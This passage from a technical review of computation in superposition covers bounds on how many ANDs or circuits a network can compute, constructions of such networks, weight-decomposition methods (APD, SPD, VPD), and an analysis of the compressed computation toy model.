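Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d outputs. For d = 10,000, this is about 7.5 million, ignoring constants.

The constants depend on depth and precision. A single layer of 10,000 neurons has 100 million weights. At one bit per weight, it has enough distinct weight settings for every ordering of about 4.8 million ANDs. Two such layers with 16 bits per weight have enough for about 126 million. These are upper limits, and a real network may compute far fewer.

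The upper limit on storage is much higher than the limit on computation. In 10,000 dimensions, the coin-flip construction gave about 72 billion directions, and if only two features are active, each can be read to within 0.2. Doubling the width squares the number of directions but only about quadruples the number of outputs the network can compute. Shi and colleagues describe this as a separation between storing the outputs of a family of tasks and being able to compute every task in the family.

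Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. The bound is only an upper limit, so a network with many parameters may still compute few features. Experiments that limit neurons but not parameters can't test whether the estimate is good. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained toy networks on the universal AND and notes that they don't come near the theoretical limits because they had more parameters than they needed.

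### Routing inputs through shared channels

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their lower bound. It computes any chosen list of m′ ANDs with order √m′ · log m′ neurons, a factor of √(log m′) more than the bound. For a million ANDs, ignoring constants, the construction takes about 20,000 neurons and the lower bound is about 4,500, while using one neuron per AND would take a million.

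At most two features may be active at once. Each feature has a random set of neurons, about 20 of them in this example, which are 1 when it is active. Averaging over the set reads the feature back. The network computes the ANDs as follows:

1. Give each output its own random set of about 20 neurons, called an output channel. Different channels may overlap.
2. Read the two inputs of each AND and add both values to every neuron in its channel.
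3. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that a neuron in the channel outputs 1 only if both inputs are active.
4. Average over the channel, and write the result into the next layer using a new random set of neurons.
5. Push every neuron in that layer to exactly 0 or 1.

One weight matrix per layer can again do both the reading and the writing, so the finished network contains only d × d matrices and never holds the features separately.

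A feature that is an input to many ANDs causes difficulty. Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that an input affects its influence. An input with an influence of 31 has to reach 31 channels, or about 620 of the 20,000 neurons. Two such inputs share about 19 neurons by chance, nearly as many as one channel contains. With an influence of 100 each, they would share about 200. The construction therefore uses output channels only for inputs with an influence of up to m′^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million outputs.

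Each input above this threshold gets one random set of neurons, which is used for every output that depends on that input. The network reads the AND of two such inputs from the neurons their sets share, as in the random-subset construction for the universal AND. This code produces more background activity, but fewer inputs use it. A million ANDs have two million places for inputs, so at most about 63,000 inputs can each appear in 32 ANDs.

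Some ANDs are mixed, combining a heavily used input with a rarely used one. For these, the network sends the rarely used input to a random part of its partner's set. Two inputs with an influence above √m′ (1,000 in the example) would still cause too much interference when active together, so an extra neuron detects this and switches off the part of the network that handles mixed ANDs. All mixed ANDs are false in this case because neither active input is rarely used.

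The constants also matter. With 20,000 neurons, the reading errors from inactive features add up to about 4 at each neuron by a rough estimate, compared with a signal of 1. These errors shrink like 1/d², where d is the width, so the network would have to be several times wider to bring them well below the signal.

The last step in the list rounds away the remaining errors, which works as long as no value lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The designer can also test every pair of active features in advance and draw new random sets if any pair fails. The layer is then always correct, so the designer can chain any number of such layers without errors building up. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later reported that small trained networks develop similar output channels.

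The restriction to two active features is harder to remove. A third active feature could make the detector switch off an AND that is true. Adler and Shavit handle k active features by running many copies of the network on random subsets of the features, so that every active pair is alone in at least one copy. This multiplies the width by a factor of order k · 2ᵏ · log m. For ten active features out of a million, the factor is about 200,000, and using one neuron per AND would take far fewer neurons. Adler and Shavit's upper and lower bounds therefore nearly match only when very few features are active. By contrast, the width in Hänni and colleagues' theorem on deep circuits grows only like k².

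Some sparsity is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer that saved more than a logarithmic factor of neurons without sparsity would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in computational complexity theory.

### Why the universal AND needs fewer neurons

The random-weight layer of Hänni and colleagues seems to break the limit. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the width it needs to make every pairwise AND readable grows only as a power of log m. The limit, √(m′ log m′), grows slightly faster than m, because there are about m²/2 pairs.

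Part of the explanation is that the universal AND is a single task. Specifying 100,000 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features takes about 360,000 bits, even if their order doesn't matter, but specifying all the pairs takes none because there is only one way to choose them all. The same layer works for every purpose, and its weights don't have to record anything about the task.

The read-off vectors provide the rest of the explanation. Specifying an order for all 499,500 ANDs takes 8.7 million bits. In the universal AND, the read-off vectors hold this information but don't count towards the width. With 10,000 neurons, they contain about 5 billion numbers, which is more than enough to hold it. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to enter another layer of d neurons in a prescribed form, so the read-off vectors become part of a d × d matrix whose weights do count.

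A layer may therefore make far more ANDs readable than the network can pass on. If 100 million one-bit weights connect two layers of 10,000 neurons, those weights can't select and arrange more than about 4.8 million arbitrary ANDs, however many are readable in the earlier layer. This limit also applies to neurons that square their inputs, which lose most of their advantage over ReLUs when the network must be able to pass on any chosen list of ANDs.

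The prescribed order is also where the bound describes trained networks least well. If a network only has to produce the right set of ANDs, in any order, Adler and Shavit's bound falls to order m′ bits when errors are allowed and the list includes at most half of all pairs. They acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate the limits for such tasks. The weaker bound may be more relevant to trained networks, because their layers learn together and nobody prescribes which direction should carry which output.

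### One trained model, pruning and distillation

Almost all orders of a million ANDs need 18.5 million bits to specify, but a particular order may need far fewer if it follows from a short rule, as alphabetical order does. A trained language model computes one particular function, so the bound sets no minimum size for it.

Adler and Shavit reply that their bound concerns the architecture before training, when it must still be able to learn many different functions. They sketch how this might extend to language models. If training on any two sufficiently different shuffles of an r-word text produced models that behave differently, the parameters would need order r log r bits. They don't prove that this condition holds.

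Pruning removes weights from a trained network, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Adler and Shavit present their result as a limit on how far either method can shrink a model while preserving its "expressibility", meaning the range of functions that its parameters can select. The limit holds in this sense, since a compression method that had to work for every order of a million ANDs would need files of at least 2.3 megabytes for almost all of those orders. But people who prune or distill a model usually want to keep what that one model does, often only on some kinds of input, and the bound doesn't limit how small they can make it.

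### Exact thresholds for reading pairwise ANDs

All these results leave out constants. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, determine the constants for a narrower problem. They assign m features independent random directions in d dimensions and activate k of the features at random. For each pair of features, a separate threshold unit adds the values read off for the two features and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a bias.

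Here d counts only the dimensions of the stored vector. Each AND has its own unit, so the units are not in superposition. The result therefore establishes how wide a representation must be for one layer to compute every AND from it, but not the minimum number of neurons needed to compute them.

Without interference, the sum is 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is. The obvious bias is 3/2, which leaves a margin of 1/2 on either side. The interference on a sum of two read-offs is typically about √(2k/d), and the chance that it exceeds 1/2 is roughly e^(−d/(16k)). Most errors come from pairs with exactly one active feature, of which there are about km. The expected number of errors is therefore about km · e^(−d/(16k)), which falls below 1 at

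d = 16k ln(km).

If ln k is much smaller than ln m, this is close to 16k ln m.

The bias of 3/2 is a poor choice, because pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two. A bias just below 2 raises the margin for pairs with one active feature from 1/2 to almost 1. Doubling the margin reduces the number of dimensions needed to a quarter, or 4k ln m.

Li and colleagues also consider requiring that every AND be correct with probability approaching 1, which halves both figures. In the table, λ₁ = √(2 ln k) and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)). The last column uses the full formulas.

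| Bias | Requirement | Dimensions | If ln k is much smaller than ln m | m = 1,000,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | expected errors vanish | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16k ln m | 5,400 |
| 3/2 | probably no errors | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8k ln m | 4,700 |
| best | expected errors vanish | 2k(√2·λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4k ln m | 3,400 |
| best | probably no errors | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2k ln m | 3,200 |

The simple constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 are misleading at this size because ln k is more than a fifth of ln m, even with only 20 of a million features active. They would give 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 dimensions, an eightfold range, while the full formulas differ by a factor of just 1.7.

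### Why the expected number of errors can be large

"Expected errors vanish" is the harder requirement to meet because a few rare inputs can produce many errors. A network that makes no errors on 999 of every 1,000 inputs and a million errors on the remaining one is perfect 99.9% of the time, but it averages 1,000 errors per input.

Errors in pairwise ANDs are rare but come in large groups because the ANDs share read-offs. If the read-off of one active feature is much too high, it raises the sum for all of that feature's pairs with inactive features, and there are nearly m such pairs.

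The formulas follow from the largest interference that is likely to occur, which is about λ₁√(k/d) among the k active features and about λ₀√(k/d) among the inactive ones. For the worst pair with one active feature, these add up, so all such pairs are correct if (λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d) is below 1/2. This is the case when d is greater than 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

The expected number of errors is the same as if every pair had its own independent interference, in which case the largest of the km sums would be about √2·√(λ₁² + λ₀²)·√(k/d). A sum reaches this value only if its active and inactive read-offs are equally far off. But with only k active features, the worst of them is seldom as far off as the worst of a million inactive ones. The two requirements differ most when k is tiny compared with m, and they coincide when ln k is close to ln m.

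The "two geometries" of the title describe the same difference. Each pair with one active feature can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the interference on the active feature and the interference on the inactive feature. These points fill a rectangle with half-sides λ₁ and λ₀, whereas independent pairs would fill a disc that extends beyond it.

The bias divides a total margin of 1 between pairs with two active features and pairs with one. Pairs with two need a margin of 2λ₁√(k/d), and pairs with one need (λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d). A bias can meet both requirements only if (3λ₁ + λ₀)√(k/d) is at most 1, which gives the last formula in the table.

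### Simulations

Whether all the ANDs are correct depends only on the read-offs of the active features and the most extreme read-offs of the inactive ones. Li and colleagues draw these few numbers from their exact distribution instead of storing every feature direction, as a direct simulation would have to.

The simulations had 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about a trillion, and used 4,096 random draws for each setting. At a width 35% above the threshold predicted for the best bias, every AND was correct in 3,984 draws with the bias given by the formula, but in only 2 draws with the bias of 3/2.

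The transition is gradual at this size. At the threshold, all the ANDs were correct in only about 15% of draws, and the theory predicts that 99% success requires a width of 1.54 times the threshold. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues replace λ₁ and λ₀ with more accurate values for finite numbers of features. The same correction would lower the last entry in the table from 3,200 to about 1,900.

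As predicted, a network could meet the requirement of probably making no errors without meeting the requirement on the expected number of errors. With a bias of 3/2 and a width 20% above the "probably no errors" threshold for that bias, 3,922 of the 4,096 draws had no errors, but the exact expected number of errors was 2.26. In an extreme test with 1,024⁶⁴ features, at 1.5 times the threshold, none of the 4,096 draws had errors, but the expected number was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. No network has that many features, but the test shows that a sample of inputs can miss the cases that contribute most to an average.

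Average accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, because nearly all pairs contain no active feature and their ANDs are trivially correct. At the threshold for the best bias, 85% of draws contained at least one wrong AND, yet the expected fraction of wrong ANDs was about 7 × 10⁻²².

### What the thresholds depend on

Li and colleagues' results apply to random directions and randomly chosen active features. If an adversary picks the active features after seeing the directions, the bias of 3/2 needs on the order of k² ln m dimensions, the same growth as the guarantee for linear decoding on every input. Whether the threshold for "probably no errors" also holds for learned directions is an open question. Active features outside the group that the layer reads also increase the number of dimensions needed. If only a quarter of the active features belong to that group, the layer needs four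 times as many dimensions.

The thresholds also depend on using a single layer. A network that first recovered each feature exactly and then computed the ANDs would need only k(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, or about 1,200 instead of 3,200 in the table's example. But it would need an intermediate layer with a neuron for every feature.

They depend even more on the assumption that features have directions. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that needs only 2k dimensions. Number the features from 1 to m and form the polynomial

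q(y) = (y − l₁)²(y − l₂)² … (y − lₖ)²,

where l₁, …, lₖ are the numbers of the active features. Its leading coefficient is always 1, so the network has to store only the other 2k coefficients. The value q(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 otherwise. The sum q(i) + q(j) is therefore 0 only if both features are active. This sum is linear in the stored coefficients, so a single threshold unit can compute the AND. For 20 active features out of a million, 40 dimensions would be enough. But the coefficients can be as large as 10²⁴⁰, and a tiny relative error in one of them would ruin the answer.

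A deeper network must also store the ANDs so that the next layer can use them. With 20 active features, 190 pairwise ANDs are true. The width that Li and colleagues prove sufficient for several layers grows in proportion to the number of active values in the stored vector, so storing all the ANDs would take roughly ten times as many dimensions as storing the original features.

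## Fitting many small networks into one large one, and decomposing weights

Adler and Shavit's bound on the number of functions a network can compute depends on the network's parameter count, not its neuron count. Two other constructions lead to the same conclusion. One lets an attention head check for many pairs of features at once, and the other runs many small networks inside a large one.

### Feature pairs in an attention head

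An attention head moves information from earlier words of a text to the current word. It gives each earlier word a score and takes most of its information from the words with the highest scores. If b is the activation vector at the current word (the query) and a the one at an earlier word (the key), the score is

score = aᵀWb,

where W is a d × d matrix. The head compresses both vectors to h dimensions before comparing them, so the rank of W is at most h. In GPT-2 small, d is 768 and h is 64.

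*Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* studies how many rules of the form "if the query has feature j, attend to keys with feature i" one attention head can apply. The attention score between a query and a key should equal the number of rules whose two features are both present.

A single rule needs only the rank-one matrix φᵢφⱼᵀ. This matrix adds (a·φᵢ)(φⱼ·b) to the score, a term that is 1 if the key has feature i and the query has feature j, and 0 otherwise. For a list of rules, W is the sum of these matrices. The scores are exact if all the feature directions are perpendicular. But each new rule generally raises the rank of W by one, so a head in GPT-2 small would reach its maximum rank after 64 rules.

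To fit more, Vaintrob and colleagues let the sum grow past rank h and then project it onto a random h-dimensional subspace. They scale the result by d/h, so that a listed pair still contributes about 1. The cost is noise. Take a key and a query that each have one active feature, neither of them in any listed pair. The score should be 0, but each term contributes about 1/√d from the key times 1/√h from the query, where the projection and scaling have raised the usual 1/√d. The signs are random, so B pairs produce a total noise of about

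√(B/(dh)).

This reaches the size of the signal when B is about dh, or 49,000 pairs in GPT-2 small. The head's query and key matrices contain 2dh weights, so Vaintrob and colleagues describe the limit as roughly one pair per parameter.

A usable head has to stay well below this limit. Keeping the typical noise at 0.1 allows about 490 pairs, almost eight times as many as the exact method allows. If ten features are active at each position, the noise is ten times larger, so 490 pairs are too many. A single feature also can't appear in more than about h pairs, because a key with that feature picks up noise of about 1/√h from each of those pairs.

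The limit applies to arbitrary lists of pairs. If one linear map turns every key feature into its partner, a low-rank approximation of that map checks all the pairs at once, and the number of pairs can grow exponentially with d. The simplest case is the identity map, which makes a head attend to earlier words that share the current word's features. Such a rule takes little information to specify, so it doesn't conflict with the counting argument.

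One reader objected that heads rarely need accurate scores, because attention mostly depends on which score is highest. A head that looks for earlier copies of the current word could then work with h = 2 for any vocabulary by placing the words around a circle, where the dot product of two points is largest when they coincide. Vaintrob and colleagues replied that this works only because a position holds exactly one word. If several features can be active at once, their directions have to be nearly perpendicular again.

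### Many circuits in one network

In October 2024, Bushnaq and Mendel extended the theory from ANDs to small networks, or circuits, that perform arbitrary tasks. They embed T circuits in one large network and assume that at most k of them are in use on any input.

The construction gives each circuit a random subspace of the large network's residual stream and copies each of the circuit's neurons onto several neurons of the large network. The number of copies is roughly the logarithm of the layer's width. Averaging the copies gives the neuron's value, and the circuit's own weights then turn these values into the circuit's next activations.

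Sharing creates noise in two ways. The subspaces overlap, so a circuit reads in part of what other circuits have written. The circuits also share neurons, so some copies fire when they shouldn't. This misfiring becomes harmless as the layers get wider, because many copies must misfire at once to distort an average. The overlap between subspaces therefore limits the number of circuits. Bushnaq and Mendel calculated that if each circuit has n parameters, the large network needs about kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

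The number of circuits that fit is therefore proportional to the number of parameters in the large network. Bushnaq and Mendel summed this up by saying there is no superposition in parameter space. A network can't carry out more distinct operations than it has parameters, even though a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions.

### What was wrong and what replaced it

The original framework's noise estimate is valid for one layer, but its calculation for several layers is not. Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq explain in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) that the errors grow too much from layer to layer.

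A circuit's weights remain in the network even when the circuit is not in use, so they still multiply any noise that reaches them and pass it on. If T circuits, each s neurons wide, share a large network with d neurons per layer, unsuppressed noise grows by a factor of about √(Ts/d) per layer. This factor is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, which is the only case where superposition is needed.

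The corrected construction drops the residual stream and uses a plain MLP:

1. Divide the d neurons of each layer into s blocks. Put the first neuron of every circuit in the first block, the second in the second block, and so on, so that a circuit never interferes with itself.
2. Within its block, copy each circuit neuron onto r neurons of the large network. Choose these so that no two circuits share more than one neuron in a block.
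3. Shuffle the circuits before assigning the next layer, so that the same ones don't keep sharing neurons.
4. Read a circuit's activations by averaging the copies.

The weight matrix of each layer is then

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T.

Here Uₜ reads the activations of circuit t from the layer below, wₜ is the circuit's own s × s weight matrix, and Eₜ writes the result onto the circuit's neurons in the next layer.

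For example, a network might have 10,000 neurons per layer and 5,000 circuits that are each 10 neurons wide, with three in use at once and r = 6. If the circuits shared no neurons, only 1,000 would fit.

The circuits in use spill over into the others. The typical error this causes in an unused circuit is √(ks/d), or about 0.05 if the signal is 1. In the next layer, part of this noise returns to the circuits in use. There are 5,000 such errors, each arrives reduced by a factor of √(s/d) ≈ 0.03, and their signs are random. They add up to

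√T · √(ks/d) · √(s/d) = √(kTs²/d²) ≈ 0.12.

This returning noise is the largest source of error. It first appears in the second layer and grows as the square root of the number of layers, reaching about 0.37 by the tenth. These figures leave out constants.

ReLUs keep the noise from growing faster. Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that small disturbances don't affect an unused circuit, so a neuron that belongs only to unused circuits outputs exactly 0. Noise can pass only through neurons that a circuit in use has activated, at most 180 of the 10,000 in the example. If noise passed through all the neurons, it would more than double in every layer.

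A neuron that should stay at 0 despite noise needs a negative bias, but the construction has no biases. Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge this and say they can fix it without changing the general result.

For a guarantee that covers every circuit on every input, they estimate that √(k²Ts² log T/d²) has to be small. In the example it is about 0.6, so some inputs would probably cause serious errors even though the typical error in early layers is small. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of circuits that fit is

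T = d²/(k²s²).

Capacity still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which was the main conclusion in 2024, because d² is the number of weights in a layer of the large network and s² the number in a layer of a circuit. The corrected estimate depends more strongly on how many circuits are active, with k² in place of k for the worst case. It also relies on the noise behaving like independent random draws, which Linsefors and Bushnaq consider reasonable but don't prove.

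When only one circuit is in use, other circuits don't disturb it in the first layer, but unused circuits still feed noise back into it in later layers. Gibson's "ping pong" construction (2025) has zero error in this case.

### Consequences for real networks and experiments

Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each circuit in a real network uses only a small fraction of the neurons, because every connection that carries signal also carries noise. They don't predict that few neurons are active at once. MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active about 20% of the time, far more than in their construction. But a network could also block noise with pairs of neurons that compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), a gentler version of Hänni and colleagues' rounding function. When x is above 1, both neurons are active, but small errors in x don't change the output.

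Their analysis also suggests that many toy experiments are too easy. A network with one computational layer has no returning noise. Linsefors trained such networks and found that their circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer, the connections became sparse. She describes this work as preliminary, and she trained the networks on squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition.

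Building a working example by hand was harder than the theory suggested. The follow-up *Rotations in Superposition* gives each circuit an indicator of whether it is in use and spreads that indicator over six pairs of neurons. Using more pairs would average out more noise, but at that network's size it would have forced some circuits to share more than one neuron. One reader took the results to show that unused circuits sometimes switch on by mistake, contrary to the assumption needed to keep the noise under control.

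### Splitting the weights

In the formula for W, every neuron serves many circuits, but the weight matrix is still a sum with one term per circuit. Researchers could therefore try to recover the circuits by splitting the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq and Mendel suggested this in 2024 and mentioned that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they did the work, was already trying it.

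The result appeared three months later, when Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Mendel is also a co-author. They write that APD "builds on work that explores the theory of computation in superposition", citing Vaintrob and colleagues as well as Bushnaq and Mendel. They also use the theory to argue that vectors of weights can describe computations that share neurons, and that a network can't have more mechanisms than parameters.

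The theory was only one of their motives, and they put others first. The paper opens with the problems of sparse autoencoders, which split activations instead of weights. Its training objective comes from the minimum description length principle, the idea that the best description of something is the shortest one. They had reason to expect from the theory that suitable parts exist in the weights, but the theory didn't include a procedure for finding them.

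APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components with three properties. They should add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Compare the sum of all the components with the original weights and penalise the difference.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
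3. Keep only the components with the largest estimated effects, run the network with their sum as its weights, and penalise any change in the output.
4. Penalise components whose weight matrices have a high rank, using a smooth substitute for the rank.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues shows what decomposing weights should produce. With five features in two dimensions, the matrix that compresses the input has five columns, one for each feature. If only feature 3 is active, the other four columns are multiplied by zero and don't affect the result. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each with one original column and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, would give at most two components because the matrix has rank 2.

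Braun and colleagues found components that point in almost exactly the right directions but are up to 11% too short. They suspect interference partly causes this. Components have to reproduce the network's actual output, including the noise from overlapping features, so each one may include a little of the others.

Their second test was the compressed computation model, a toy network with 50 neurons built to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). APD started with 130 components, because some become useless during training, and found one for each function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output as long as the relevant ones stayed. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this happened more often when the neurons were split between two layers.

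APD takes too much compute and memory to use on real models. Every component is as large as the whole network, and in the worst case there are as many components as parameters. For a network with 67 million parameters, the components would then contain about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ numbers in total. Braun and colleagues also report often needing extensive tuning to find the right solution. The user has to choose in advance how many components may be active, which is unknown for a real network.

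### Smaller pieces and random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD five months after APD. SPD changes both APD's components and its test of whether a component matters.

SPD splits each weight matrix into matrices of rank one, called subcomponents. Specifying a rank-one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes only two vectors of 1,000 numbers each, rather than a million separate entries. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as computation in superposition requires. Subcomponents that are always active together can later be grouped into larger components.

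The theory gives this design some support. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, a circuit's contribution to a d × d weight matrix has rank at most s, and many circuits fit only if s is far below d. Braun and colleagues had already cited the 2024 theory as a reason to expect components that are low-rank or confined to a few layers, and had suggested that using such components would reduce the computing resources APD needs.

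SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a very small network for each subcomponent, which predicts the subcomponent's importance g, between 0 and 1, on the current input. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. The subcomponent therefore stays intact if g = 1 and may shrink by any amount if g = 0. A further penalty pushes g towards 0 unless the subcomponent is needed.

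Subcomponents are shrunk by random amounts because a test that removes all the unimportant ones at once can miss a bad split. If two of them cancel each other on some input, removing both leaves the output unchanged. Random amounts almost never shrink both equally, so the output changes, which pushes training toward a better split.

The table compares the learned components with the columns of the toy model's weight matrix. A cosine similarity of 1 means their directions match exactly, and a length ratio of 1 means their lengths are equal.

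| Toy model | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the toy network with five features. Methods that describe a layer by its activations can split even this trivial step into ever finer features. SPD found five subcomponents for the features and only two for the identity matrix, the minimum for a matrix of rank 2. APD failed on this model.

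*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which also looks for directions in the weights that are needed on few inputs. It learns these directions by reconstructing gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights themselves.

### A small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Instead of removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, VPD searches on each input for the partial removal that most damages the output, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

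Random tests can be too lenient. Suppose there are 1,000 unimportant subcomponents. Removing any one of them shifts an output by 0.01, upwards for half of them and downwards for the rest, and the shifts add up. Removing about half of the subcomponents at random typically shifts the output by only 0.16, but removing the 500 whose removal shifts it upwards shifts it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. Researchers had previously applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but had not measured how well the result withstood adversarial removal.

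They compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a layer by learning a sparse set of simple functions from its inputs to its outputs. They report that VPD reproduces the model's behavior better for a given number of active parts, has parts that are about as easy to interpret, and is less prone to splitting one feature into several.

Some of the results resemble the theory of attention heads. VPD describes attention scores through pairs of rank-one pieces, one from the query weights and one from the key weights. One query subcomponent responds to certain copula verbs, such as "is". Together with a particular key subcomponent, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. This is the kind of feature pair Vaintrob and colleagues described, except that subcomponents in the trained model typically span several heads. The example doesn't show that the model checks more pairs than its heads have dimensions,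 so it isn't evidence of superposition.

### Whether a decomposition is correct

The compressed computation model shows how hard these methods are to check. APD split the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream into about 100 components, one for each function. Braun and colleagues counted this as a case where APD had found the true mechanisms. SPD found 50 subcomponents in the same matrix, most of them active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50. They now consider the earlier result wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of the number of active components.

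SPD's result also depends on how strongly it penalizes importance. If the penalty is too strong, the same matrix splits into roughly one subcomponent per function, much as it did with APD. If the penalty is too weak, many subcomponents of the input matrix become active for a single feature. The stronger setting makes the masked network worse at reproducing the original output, which gives Bushnaq and colleagues a reason to reject it. But they admit that they were originally unsure how this matrix should be decomposed, even though the model was built as a test case.

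They also say that SPD's result seems to match predictions from a mathematical framework for computation in superposition. The framework was unpublished at the time, so readers could not check the predictions, and a match noticed afterwards is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

A more basic problem is that APD measures simplicity by the rank of weight matrices, which depends on how a network is divided into layers. Braun and colleagues concede that the same computation can count as simple in one layer and complicated when spread over several. SPD and VPD start with subcomponents of individual matrices and leave joining them across layers to a later step. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering method for this in 2026 but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents separately.

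Nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one would first have to accept that real networks have true mechanisms. Surviving adversarial removal is a demanding test that doesn't require knowing those mechanisms, but more than one decomposition may pass it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used their decomposition to edit the model's weights by hand, rewriting part of how it predicts emotions. They report that the edit worked predictably. This supports their interpretation of the edited subcomponents, but the edit covers one behavior and doesn't test whether the rest of the decomposition is correct.

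## Whether training finds these solutions

An explicit construction proves only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may find quite different ones. Since 2025, several researchers have trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and worked out what the networks learned. Braun and colleagues built the compressed computation model as a test case for decomposing weights, and for this purpose it had to compute more functions than it has neurons.

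### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The compressed computation model has 100 input features, each usually 0 and otherwise a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix W_E maps each feature to a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons without biases takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it, and the transpose of W_E then maps the stream to 100 outputs. Output i should equal xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The stream already carries xᵢ, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(xᵢ). The stream has ten dimensions per feature, so any superposition must be in the computation rather than the storage.

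The naive baseline is a network that uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. Ignoring a function causes a squared error of ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6 if x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Half the functions have this error and half have none, so the loss per active feature is 1/12, or 0.0833.

The trained network had a lower loss than this, and its neurons each contributed to several outputs. Braun and colleagues concluded that it performed more computations than it had neurons. They hesitated to call this computation in superposition because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should. They couldn't confirm this, so they called it "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

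### A linear term in the targets

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the residual stream. They had presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. If W′_in and W′_out are the weights into and out of the 50 neurons, then

output = W_Eᵀ(W_E x + W′_out ReLU(W′_in W_E x))

= W_EᵀW_E x + W_out ReLU(W_in x),

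target − output = ReLU(x) + Mx − W_out ReLU(W_in x),

where W_in = W′_in W_E, W_out = W_EᵀW′_out and M = I − W_EᵀW_E. The last line is also the error of a plain one-layer network, with no residual stream, whose target is ReLU(x) + Mx. Training the original model is therefore equivalent to training this simpler one.

M would be zero if the feature directions were exactly perpendicular. With random directions, its diagonal is zero and each other entry is the negative of the overlap between two directions, typically about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 in magnitude. So each target contains small random amounts of the other 99 features, which Braun and colleagues had not intended.

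Bhagat and colleagues trained the simpler network with different matrices M. With the M that a random embedding produces, they reproduced the original results. A random M with entries of typical size 0.02 also gave a loss below the naive baseline on sparse inputs, but M = 0 did not. As the size of the entries increased from zero, the loss fell until the size reached about 0.03, then rose.

The mixing might only have helped training find a good solution, which would then work without it. To test this possibility, a network trained with mixing was trained further on targets without mixing. Its loss went straight back to the naive baseline.

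The weights also appeared to depend on M, since each neuron read from and wrote to directions that lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace, spanned by the directions that I + M stretches most. Bhagat and colleagues then built weights by hand from M alone, approximating it as a product of two smaller matrices, one with no negative entries. This network also beat the baseline over a range of mixing strengths. But its loss was higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse, so the construction does not fully explain the trained solution. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs, without error bars.

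### Why squared error favours dropping half the functions

When M = 0, the network can't beat the baseline on very sparse inputs because the rank of its output matrix is limited. Suppose exactly one feature is active, with a value of 1. The 100 possible inputs produce 100 columns of outputs, and a perfect network would produce the identity matrix. But every column is a weighted sum of the same 50 columns of W_out, so the output matrix has rank at most 50. The total squared difference between the 100 × 100 identity matrix and any matrix of rank at most 50 is at least 50.

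Without biases, the outputs grow in proportion to a single active input, so the same limit holds for every positive value. Averaging this limit over the inputs gives a loss of at least 0.0833 per feature, which equals the loss of the naive baseline. A network that shares its neurons equally among all 100 functions can at best match this loss, by returning each function at half strength and leaking small amounts into the other outputs. If two features are active, their signals also interfere in the shared neurons but not in the naive solution, so sharing neurons gives no advantage in squared error.

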